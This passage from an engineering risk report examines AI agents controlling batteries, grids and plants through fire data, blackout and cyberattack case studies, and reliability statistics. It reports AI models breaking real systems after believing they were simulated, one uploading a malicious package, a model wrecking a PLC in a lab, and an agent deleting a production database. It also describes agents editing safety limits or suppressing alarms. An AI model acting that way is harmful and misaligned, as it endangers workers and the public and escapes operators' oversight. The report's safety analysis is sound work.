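South Korea had 27 of the 30 incidents that the database records for those two years. The government had subsidised batteries heavily, and without strong safety standards in place, the number installed rose from 30 in 2013 to 947 in 2018. An expert panel blamed poor installation and operating procedures, and missing or inadequate electrical protection and controls, according to Utility Dive. Many of the fires started when the battery was more than 90% full. EPRI classifies these as control failures because tighter limits could have prevented them, but acknowledges that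 defective cells may also have contributed.

If a BMS's own limits are too wide, it will accept the charging command and can't prevent this kind of failure. For the 100 MW battery, a 90% charge ceiling would leave 20 MWh unused, and an agent rewarded only for revenue would have a reason to ask to use that capacity.

The failure rate per unit of installed capacity fell by 97% between 2018 and 2023, and by 99% between 2018 and 2025. EPRI still counted 15 incidents in 2023, compared with 16 in 2018, and EPRI Journal (2026) reports that deployments grew about 65-fold over that period. Each battery is therefore much safer than it was, mainly because of better design and practice, but fires still happen every year.

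Of the failures in batteries of known age, 72% occurred during construction, commissioning or the first two years of operation. An owner who gives an agent write access as soon as the plant opens would be testing it when hidden installation faults are most likely to appear, and would find it hard to tell the agent's errors from those faults. The low number of failures in old batteries is weak evidence about ageing, since few old batteries exist.

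### From a bad command to thermal runaway

Thermal runaway begins when a cell produces heat faster than it can lose it. A simple heat balance for one cell is:

C · dT/dt = I²R + q(T) − k(T − T₀)

C is the heat needed to warm the cell by one degree, T is the cell's temperature and T₀ is the coolant's. I²R is the heat that the current I produces in the cell's resistance R, and q(T) is the heat from chemical reactions inside the cell. The coefficient k measures how well the cooling works. At normal temperatures q is close to zero, but it grows roughly exponentially as the cell warms, while the cooling grows only in proportion to the difference between T and T₀. Above a certain temperature, the reactions produce more heat than the cooling can remove, even with no current flowing.

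A charging error can take a cell there in five steps (the temperatures are approximate and vary with the cell's chemistry):

1. The EMS reads the battery as 90% full and keeps charging. One group of cells has aged faster than the rest and is already full.
2. The voltage of those cells passes its limit, which is about 3.65 V for lithium iron phosphate cells and 4.2 V for many nickel-based ones. The BMS should stop the charging here. It has to act on the highest cell voltage, because the average still looks normal.
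3. If charging continues, metallic lithium builds up on the negative electrode and the cell heats up. The BMS should disconnect the module when it reaches its temperature limit, often around 60°C.
4. At around 80 to 120°C, a protective film on the negative electrode breaks down and releases more heat. Disconnecting the module now removes the I²R term, but the reactions may keep the temperature rising.
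5. The separator between the electrodes melts and the cell short-circuits internally. It releases flammable, toxic gas and heats its neighbours, which can go through the same process.

The BMS therefore has to act by the third step. After that, cell spacing, fire barriers, ventilation and fire suppression determine how far the fire spreads.

A cooling error usually takes longer. Suppose the 100 MW battery contains 1,250 tonnes of cells, warming each tonne by 1°C takes 1 MJ, and the cells turn 4% of their power into heat at full output. With the cooling off, that 4 MW of heat would warm the cells by about 12°C an hour. At 40 MW of output, the heat would drop to 0.64 MW, because it varies with the square of the current, and the cells would warm by less than 2°C an hour. The BMS would have plenty of time to reduce the power or disconnect the battery.

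Those figures are averages, and a blocked coolant channel can overheat one module while the rest stay cool. If the nearest temperature sensor is at the other end of the module, the BMS may respond late. Overcooling is also a risk in humid air, because water can condense on live parts.

A single bad charging command can start a fire only if something else is also wrong, such as a failed sensor, a disabled battery management system (BMS) or a limit that is too high. An agent that can edit BMS limits could both send the bad command and remove the limit that would have stopped it.

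### Battery fires without a bad command

Rainwater caused the fire at the Elkhorn battery in Moss Landing, California, on 20 September 2022. Installers had fitted a vent shield badly and dislodged a valve, which left a hole in the enclosure. Water came in and caused electrical arcing, and one battery unit went into thermal runaway. Opening a module's contactors, the switches that connect it to the rest of the plant, cannot stop a short circuit on the battery side of those switches.

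At Elkhorn, the control system recorded alarms for lost insulation two days before the fire but did not pass them on properly to the operator. EPRI concluded that proper reporting could have kept the initial fault from becoming a fire, and therefore classified the incident as both an installation failure and a failure in the design of the controls.

At the Victoria Big Battery in Australia in 2021, a coolant leak during commissioning led to a fire that spread across two units. EPRI notes that in some commissioning fires, monitoring and communications were not yet online, so a leak or insulation fault could grow undetected. In 2023, one flawed enclosure design let water into batteries in New York and Idaho, causing three incidents.

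### Thirty-seven plants that cut output together

A solar farm, wind farm or battery can also endanger the grid by protecting itself. On 15 June 2024, a wildfire in California caused a short circuit on a 500 kV transmission line. The line's protection worked normally and disconnected it. But 37 solar, wind and battery plants reduced their output in response, and the grid lost 934 MW, about 4% of demand at the time. CAISO, NERC and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) describes this event and three similar ones in the previous three months, the largest of which reduced output by 1,046 MW. WECC oversees the reliability of the western North American grid.

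An inverter measures the voltage at its terminals and can disconnect within milliseconds if the reading is abnormal. A short circuit many kilometres away can briefly lower that voltage, causing some inverters to trip, or disconnect. Others stay connected but stop feeding current until the fault has cleared. NERC's *San Fernando Disturbance Report* found that, in an earlier event, most of the inverters that stopped feeding current in this way then took much longer than a second to return to their previous output. California's connection agreements require newer plants to stay online through a normally cleared fault for up to 150 milliseconds.

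The settings that govern this response are often tighter than necessary. In a 2023 NERC survey, less than a third of the reported inverter settings reflected what the equipment could withstand. In one of the four events of 2024, owners had already corrected their settings, but a firmware update restored the old ones and the plants tripped again. CAISO, NERC, and WECC recommend that owners understand and approve every change in such an update.

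The error in these events was in stored settings and, like a wrong droop setting, went unnoticed until the grid had a fault. A safety filter that checks setpoints would not have caught it, because nobody sent a wrong setpoint. An agent with permission to update firmware or tune inverters could introduce the same error at every site it manages.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by rising voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the panel's final report, attributes the blackout to several factors acting together.

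Voltage on a power grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth between equipment each cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was:

Q = P · tan φ

A plant absorbs reactive power Q = P tan φ, where P is its output and the angle φ follows from the power factor it must maintain. With a power factor of 0.98, a solar farm that generates 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power). If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10 Mvar, and the local voltage rises. Commands to generate less therefore unintentionally raised the voltage.

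The panel found that rapid changes in these plants' setpoints caused rapid changes in voltage. Other means of controlling voltage were also weak. Some conventional power plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV lines, close to the voltage at which plants disconnected, while Portugal allowed up to 420 kV.

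Three groups of power plants in Spain then shut down within 20 seconds, and the grid lost about 2,000 MW. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Many protection settings did not meet the requirements or the grid's needs. Automatic systems cut off customers to balance supply and demand, but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that cutting off customers raised the voltage even more. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the first of the three losses.

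Half an hour earlier, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the final report, lists these oscillations among the causes. Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, attributes the first, which lasted about five minutes and repeated 0.63 times a second, to malfunctioning controls at an unnamed solar plant. He describes the second, which repeated 0.21 times a second, as a familiar kind of swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed possible faults inside a generating plant for both oscillations, but its own conduct is under investigation.

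Grid operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so the voltage rose. An agent told to damp an oscillation could have made the same choice unless its operating envelope also included voltage across the region.

Investigators could not explain every shutdown in the Spain and Portugal blackout. Some plant owners had no fault recordings for the generators that tripped before the blackout, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

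### The attack on Polish wind and solar sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at the grid connections of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The grid companies could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely, but the farms continued to generate. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, concludes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. Even the loss of all the affected sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

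The missing protections were basic. Remote logins open to the internet did not require a second form of identification, and much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. Some controllers could check whether new firmware was genuine, but the owners had not turned this check on.

The farms kept running because their local controls did not need the remote link. At two sites, the attackers also disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. This had no immediate effect on output, but a short circuit before the relays were repaired could have damaged the equipment they protect.

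CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the same attackers reached a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. They entered from a wind farm through a private mobile network configured to let any connected device communicate with any other. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff restored them from backups quickly enough that customers kept their heat and electricity. Maintenance was under way at the plant, and staff at first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake.

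*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counts 57 publicly known cyberattacks with physical effects in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Most were ransomware, and many of those stopped production without affecting industrial controls. Ginter works for a company that sells security equipment, but the count probably understates the total because it includes only deliberate attacks with confirmed physical consequences.

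### The refrigeration plant in Israel

In May 2026, an attacker caused much more physical damage at an Israeli food producer with two industrial carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. Engineers investigating rising temperatures found that someone had changed the controllers' setpoints, safety limits and alarm limits. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports the findings of Profero, the security company that handled the response. Profero blames a group directed by the Iranian state.

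On the older system, the attacker changed only such values, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also forced open the valves that hold pressure in parts of the circuit. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors, which are built for gas, and destroyed three of them. The rebuild took most of a week, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

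The system's relief valves opened and released the carbon dioxide into the air, which apparently kept the pipes and vessels from bursting even though the controller had the wrong limits. The valves could not protect the compressors. The safety limits that might have stopped the compressors were in the same controllers as the setpoints, so the attacker could change both. A separate liquid detector wired to stop each compressor would have been harder to defeat.

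Help Net Security argues that attackers seldom cause such damage because few of them understand the machinery, and that AI could help more of them understand it. An operator's own agent already has a login and the plant's manuals, and it can write by mistake the same values an attacker would use to destroy a compressor.

### What protection stops, and what an agent changes

Independent protection works best when it can measure the danger at one piece of equipment and remove it by disconnecting or releasing something. It works much less well when disconnecting equipment is itself dangerous, as in Spain, or when no switch can isolate the fault, as at Elkhorn.

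| Failure | Does independent protection stop it? | An agent raises the risk if it can... | An agent lowers the risk if it can... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharging or overheating by command | Yes, if sensors and limits are correct | Change BMS limits or disable cooling | Reduce power early in warm cells |
| Charging limit set too high | No, because the command is within the limit | Raise the limit to earn more | Keep a wider margin |
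| Water, leaks and bad wiring | Only partly; barriers can limit the spread | Suppress or reset alarms | Alert staff to early warnings |
| Many inverters trip together | No; their own protection causes the loss | Change settings or firmware across a fleet | Find settings that differ from the approved ones |
| Voltage cascade | No; each disconnection adds to it | Change output quickly at many sites | Forecast high voltage and warn operators |
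| Machinery damaged through its valves | Only if a separate device protects the machine | Override valves and edit safety limits | Detect an unusual combination of valve positions |

Most of the possible benefits in the table require little authority. An agent at Elkhorn could have reported two days of insulation alarms to someone with read access alone, and a fixed rule that forwarded them would have worked just as well. Comparing inverter settings with an approved list after each update also needs no write access. The added risks come mainly from permission to change limits, settings or alarms. The exception is correlated behaviour across sites, which ordinary setpoints can cause.

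Integration faults, the largest known cause of battery fires, would mostly occur with or without an agent. But they affect how well a plant is protected against an agent's mistakes. In factory audits that EPRI cites, 26% of the battery units inspected had a defect in the fire suppression system and 18% in the cooling system. An owner who plans to let an agent work the cells harder should test both systems on site first.

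## Why no safety failure by an operator's own agent is on record

As of early December 2026, no AI agent authorised by a plant's operator is publicly known to have caused an injury, major damage or the loss of a safety function at a power plant or factory. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because few agents have had enough authority to cause such a failure, and several kinds of failure would never reach a public database.

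The claim that no safety failure by an operator's own agent is on record excludes failures caused by an intruder's agent, even one that uses the operator's login. It also excludes failures by robots that repeat fixed movements, which are not agents because no learned model chooses their actions. It covers failures that hurt nobody. For example, if an agent raised the temperature at which the battery management system (BMS) disconnects a module, that would count as a failure, because the 100 MW battery would have lost a safety function before any cell overheated.

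Web searches found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, or in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Neither collection was checked entry by entry, and the searches only partly covered the months since September 2026, so the claim is provisional.

More specialised incident collections add little. Ginter and colleagues counted 57 cyberattacks but deliberately left out errors and software failures, so their count could not include a mistake by an operator's own agent. EPRI's battery database includes accidents, but not those involving home batteries, or dangerous commands that a battery management system blocked.

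### Robots and other borderline entries

Both AI databases contain physical accidents. The closest to a counterexample is a 2021 fire at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado. According to news reports in the AI Incident Database, three robots collided and started a fire that around 100 firefighters fought. Ocado ran the robots itself. The reports do not establish whether a learned model or a conventional traffic program chose their routes. If it was a learned model, the claim would still hold for power plants and factories but not for warehouses.

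Other entries involve ordinary industrial robots. The AI Incident Database's *Manufacturing Robot Failure Caused Factory Worker's Death in India* describes a machine that fell on a worker after a sensor fault. Accidents of this kind are evidence about guards, sensors and maintenance, and they happened long before factories used learned models.

A humanoid robot is a closer parallel to a learned controller. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes a robot that thrashed about during a test in China and knocked over the computer controlling it. According to the entry, the cause was badly tuned algorithms that were trying to rebalance the robot. Only a complete power shutdown stopped it. Developers often train such balance controllers by reinforcement learning, but the entry does not establish that this one was trained that way.

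AI can also damage equipment without sending it any command. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the rapidly changing power demand of AI computing is wearing out batteries, generators and cooling units in data centres. The electrical load causes this wear, so limiting an agent's authority would not prevent it.

### Tests and attacks on industrial controllers

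In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made a PLC permanently unusable in a laboratory test. Forescout's researchers were using Claude to develop an attack on the device, and Claude did the damage while trying to improve a version of the attack that already worked. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the researchers had to guide Claude past false leads and dead ends. The test destroyed only one controller, but it is the closest known case to a safety failure by an operator's own agent, because the people in charge had authorised the work and did not intend the damage.

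The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight attack scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. They had not seen the systems before, and they adapted when something blocked them. Agents being too limited to operate industrial equipment therefore can't explain why no safety failure is on record.

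Outside the laboratory, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker got into the office network but failed to breach the plant's controls, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The security company Dragos found that the attacker had not planned beforehand to target industrial equipment, according to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026). Claude independently identified the plant network as important and looked for ways in.

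In August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes the activity as reconnaissance and preparation and reports no physical damage. Yet the entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, classifies the case as an incident that has already caused harm, with an explanation written by an AI system. A count based only on such labels would include harm that the official account does not report.

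### Models that mistook the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake,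 but it continued the attack in most replays.

The owner of a battery could make a similar configuration error. Suppose engineers test an agent on a simulated copy of the 100 MW battery, but one network address still leads to the real EMS. They tell the agent to try extreme commands to find the simulated battery's limits, and it sends those commands to real cells. Telling the agent which plant is real is a poor safeguard, since that information may be wrong. A test network with no physical route to the battery would prevent the accident whatever the agent concluded.

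The incidents also weaken the evidence from simulated plants. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Similarly, whether an agent breaks a temperature limit or behaves well in a simulated plant doesn't show how it would act if it believed the plant was real.

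The comparison is limited because the models were instructed to attack a target and ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A dispatch agent has no such instructions, but it does have a goal, and Anthropic found that the models kept pursuing theirs even when this could cause harm. A reinforcement-learning controller that maps measurements to a valve position does not judge whether the plant is real, so only language-model agents can misjudge this. The equivalent problem for learned controllers is a simulator that differs from the plant.

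### Few agents with write access, and little operating time

Agents in offices cause damage while using permissions their owners gave them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a software company. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software and benefits from a high count, but even if the true number were much smaller, the lack of recorded cases at plants would still need explaining.

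The simplest explanation is that few agents in plants can send commands to equipment. Krans and Idzikowski report that most industrial deployments only monitor and notify, and the suppliers of large power plants describe their AI as advisory. Such an agent can still contribute to an accident by giving bad advice, but a person has to act on that advice and will probably be listed in the report as the cause of the accident.

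The operating time is also short. The longest published records of AI setting industrial valves are from Yokkaichi (more than four years), Kawasaki (almost three) and Fadhili (a little over one). If all three have kept running, they total roughly eight plant-years. Only about five of those years certainly involved reinforcement learning, because Kawasaki's learning method is unknown.

Language-model agents have been in use for even less time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and most of the products that can act on equipment date from 2026. The brewery in Colorado has not published how many hours its agent has run. Home energy agents could build up experience quickly, since 10,000 homes produce 10,000 installation-years in one year. But that experience would come from small batteries with their makers' own protection, and a 100 MW site has different hazards.

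Australia's battery-bidding software has run for much longer, and at many sites. Its record cannot supply the missing evidence about AI agents' safety, because fixed equations make most of the software's decisions and keep them within the battery's limits.

These two explanations have the best evidence, and together they are enough to explain the clean record. With eight plant-years of operation, the absence of a serious failure would be unsurprising even if agents caused one every ten years. Some observers expect the record to end soon. IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that misconfigured AI could shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast is a judgement about risk and adds no operating data.

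### Errors that protection systems catch

Protection systems may also have stopped commands that would have caused accidents. This is plausible because the published deployments kept their interlocks and alarms, and checks caught many errors by the laboratory agents. On the two-heater rig, for example, they rejected 59 proposals. But no operator has published how often a safety filter or protection system blocked an agent at a working plant.

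Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three valve-control systems sent one dangerous command a year, and interlocks stopped 99 out of 100. Over eight plant-years, the systems would send about eight dangerous commands and cause an expected 0.08 accidents, so the chance of seeing no accident would be about 92%. The record would probably be clean because of the interlocks, even though each system was making a dangerous error every year.

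That error rate would matter most if an owner connected the same agent to a plant with weaker protection.

### Weak reporting

The AI Incident Database depends partly on voluntary reports. McGregor's *When AI Systems Fail*, the article that introduced the database, asks the public to submit them. A plant owner has little reason to report a failure, especially if it was brief and nobody outside noticed. Journalists are more likely to cover fires and blackouts than a tripped protection relay.

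Even injuries can take years to become public. According to the OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023), a robot at Tesla's Texas factory hurt an engineer's back and arm in 2021, and the company reportedly concealed the event for two years. The AI Incident Database's *A Robot at a Tesla Factory in Texas Allegedly Injured an Engineer* mentions evidence that the factory under-reported workplace accidents. The robot handled car parts, and neither entry establishes that a learned model controlled it, so the case is evidence only about disclosure.

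The law requires reports of some accidents, but the duties depend mostly on the amount of harm or the type of company:

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
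| EU NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Mainly medium and large companies in energy and other important sectors | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72, final report within a month after that |
| US workplace safety rules (OSHA) | Employers | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 for the others |
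| US Department of Energy rules | Utilities and certain other electricity companies | Large disturbances, such as 50,000 customers without power for an hour | From one hour, depending on the event |

The AI Act is the only one of the four with a reporting duty specific to AI. That duty will not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027, and then only to high-risk ones, which probably excludes an agent that only dispatches a battery. NIS2 could cover a failure by such an agent, because the directive's definition of an incident includes accidents that interrupt a service as well as attacks. But a company that owns one battery and employs few people may be too small to fall under NIS2, and national authorities do not normally publish individual reports.

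American cybersecurity law has a different gap. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports to CISA within 72 hours, under rules that CISA must write. The law defines an incident as something that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority". An agent that sends a harmful setpoint with the owner's permission has that authority, so its mistake would probably not count. Other reporting can be voluntary. In the Siemens advisory, NSA, CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE) "encouraged" organisations to report suspicious activity and reminded those that must report to DOE to follow its rules.

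California also requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. But a developer may never learn of an incident at a customer's battery.

Three mishaps at the 100 MW battery, if it were in Texas, would have very different chances of becoming public:

- The agent overheats a module, and the BMS disconnects it. The federal rules in the table require no report.
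- The agent trips the whole site for a day. The loss of 100 MW is far below the 1,400 MW at which NERC's event-reporting standard requires a report of lost generation in Texas.
- The agent starts a fire that puts a technician in hospital. The employer must tell OSHA within 24 hours, but its short description of the accident need not mention the agent.

A report of the overheated module would be the most useful to other owners, because it would reveal a dangerous error before anyone was hurt. Aviation collects such near misses separately from accidents, through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. Plant operators have no comparable public system for agents.

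### Causes recorded as something else

The public record of an accident can also omit an agent that helped cause it. Suppose an agent cycles a battery hard for two years, always within permitted limits. A worn cell then develops an internal short circuit and catches fire. Investigators find the short circuit and record a cell failure. To identify the agent's contribution, they would need its past commands, the temperature history and a calculation of how a gentler schedule would have aged the cells.

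EPRI's root-cause study of battery failures found that investigators often lack that much information. At the Polish heat and power plant, staff first mistook a cyberattack for a contractor's error. An agent's error could be just as easy to misread, because the agent sends its commands through an approved connection.

Shared logins make the problem worse because they record an agent's commands under a person's name. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* notes that an AI assistant working in a technician's session has all of that technician's permissions.

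Even a developer with complete records can misjudge the cause of an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed their targets were simulated. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic also missed a January incident in its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. Few plant owners keep comparable records or have specialists who could replay an agent's decisions.

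Gradual harm is even easier to miss. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the joint guidance by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, lists among the risks of AI in plants that models drift over time and that safety processes are bypassed. A model that gets slightly worse each month produces no single event for an investigator to examine.

Weak reporting and wrong attribution could cause the public record to miss a failure, but they are not evidence that one happened. No one has measured how many failures have been missed this way, and there may be none.

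### What zero failures can prove

Statistics can turn a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T plant-years is:

P(0) = e^(−λT)

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate λ at which the probability of seeing no failures in T plant-years falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/T, known as the rule of three. After 100 plant-years without a failure, the bound is 0.03 failures per plant-year, or one in about 33 plant-years, though the true rate may be far lower.

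The calculation assumes that every failure becomes public. If only a fraction r does, failures enter the public record at a rate of rλ, and the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(rT). If one failure in ten becomes public, 100 plant-years with no failure on record are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3 failures per plant-year. Nobody knows r for agents in plants, so the second column of results below is an illustration.

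| Clean record | Upper bound if all failures are public | Upper bound if one in ten is public |
|---|---|---|
| 100 plant-years | 0.03 a year | 0.3 a year |
| 8 plant-years, the published valve-control records | About 0.4 a year | About 4 a year |
| 5 plant-years, those known to use reinforcement learning | 0.6 a year | 6 a year |
| Language-model agents with write access | No published operating time | No published operating time |

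The published record is therefore compatible with a serious failure every two or three years at each plant. Engineers at Yokkaichi have better grounds for confidence than an outsider who relies only on the absence of reported accidents, because they know how their controller was limited and what it did each day.

Functional safety demands much lower rates. For a safety function that works continuously, IEC 61508 states the target as dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1, the least demanding level, requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, an operating record can support that figure only after 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure:

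3 ÷ 0.00001 per hour = 300,000 hours ≈ 34 plant-years

The eight published plant-years amount to about 70,000 hours, less than a quarter of the failure-free hours needed for SIL 1. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 plant-years. Each higher SIL needs ten times as much evidence, so SIL 2 would take about 340 plant-years without a failure. Operating hours alone would not earn a certificate, because the standard also regulates how engineers specify, develop and modify the system.

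An agent that only schedules a battery does not need a SIL if other equipment performs the safety functions. But one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours is also the lowest rate that engineers in the process industry may assume for an ordinary control system. To justify that rate from the agent's record alone, an owner would need the same 34 plant-years.

Thirty-four batteries running the same agent would produce 34 plant-years of operation in one year, but all of them would operate through the same summer, under the same market rules and perhaps in the same mild grid conditions. One battery running for 34 years would go through 34 summers. If the agent fails only in an extreme heatwave, the fleet's single year may not reveal that weakness.

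A learned model's errors recur whenever a particular state does. If the cells come close to their temperature limit for ten hours a year, the agent would face that condition for only 340 hours in 34 plant-years. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate during those hours would be 3/340, or about 0.9% per hour, which is almost 900 times the SIL 1 limit. Long periods away from the temperature limit lower the bound on the average failure rate but add little evidence about failures near it. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can supply more hours near the limit, provided the simulated plant behaves like the real one.

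### Why a model update weakens earlier evidence

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same throughout T. An update to the model can change its response to any input, including states that the old version handled correctly, so failure-free hours from before the update can't be counted toward T for the new version.

The size of such changes is hard to predict. In Anthropic's recreated test, its newer models took the harmful action much less often than Mythos 5 had, but on the simulated heaters, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-3.5. The home-outage experiment showed that new instructions can matter as much as a new model. For this purpose, a version of an agent includes its model, prompt, tools and data sources.

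Frequent updates make the required 300,000-hour record almost impossible to collect at one plant. If a vendor changes the agent every three months, each version runs for about 2,190 hours at a site. The vendor would need 137 sites to complete the record by the next update, which would then make the evidence outdated. A reinforcement-learning controller is easier to assess because engineers can leave it unchanged for years, whereas a cloud-based language model may change on the provider's schedule.

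If the two versions behave alike on a large set of old cases, an owner could reasonably give the old record some weight. For example, counting 34 earlier plant-years at one-fifth of their value would leave 6.8 plant-years and raise the upper bound from about 0.09 to 0.44 failures a year. The one-fifth is a judgement, and the old cases are least likely to include the rare states that matter most.

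After an agent's model is updated, earlier tests of an unchanged safety filter or battery management system (BMS) remain more reliable than earlier tests of the agent. A test that proved the filter or BMS blocks a 110 MW command is valid whichever model sends the command. The update can still change how often the plant relies on that protection.
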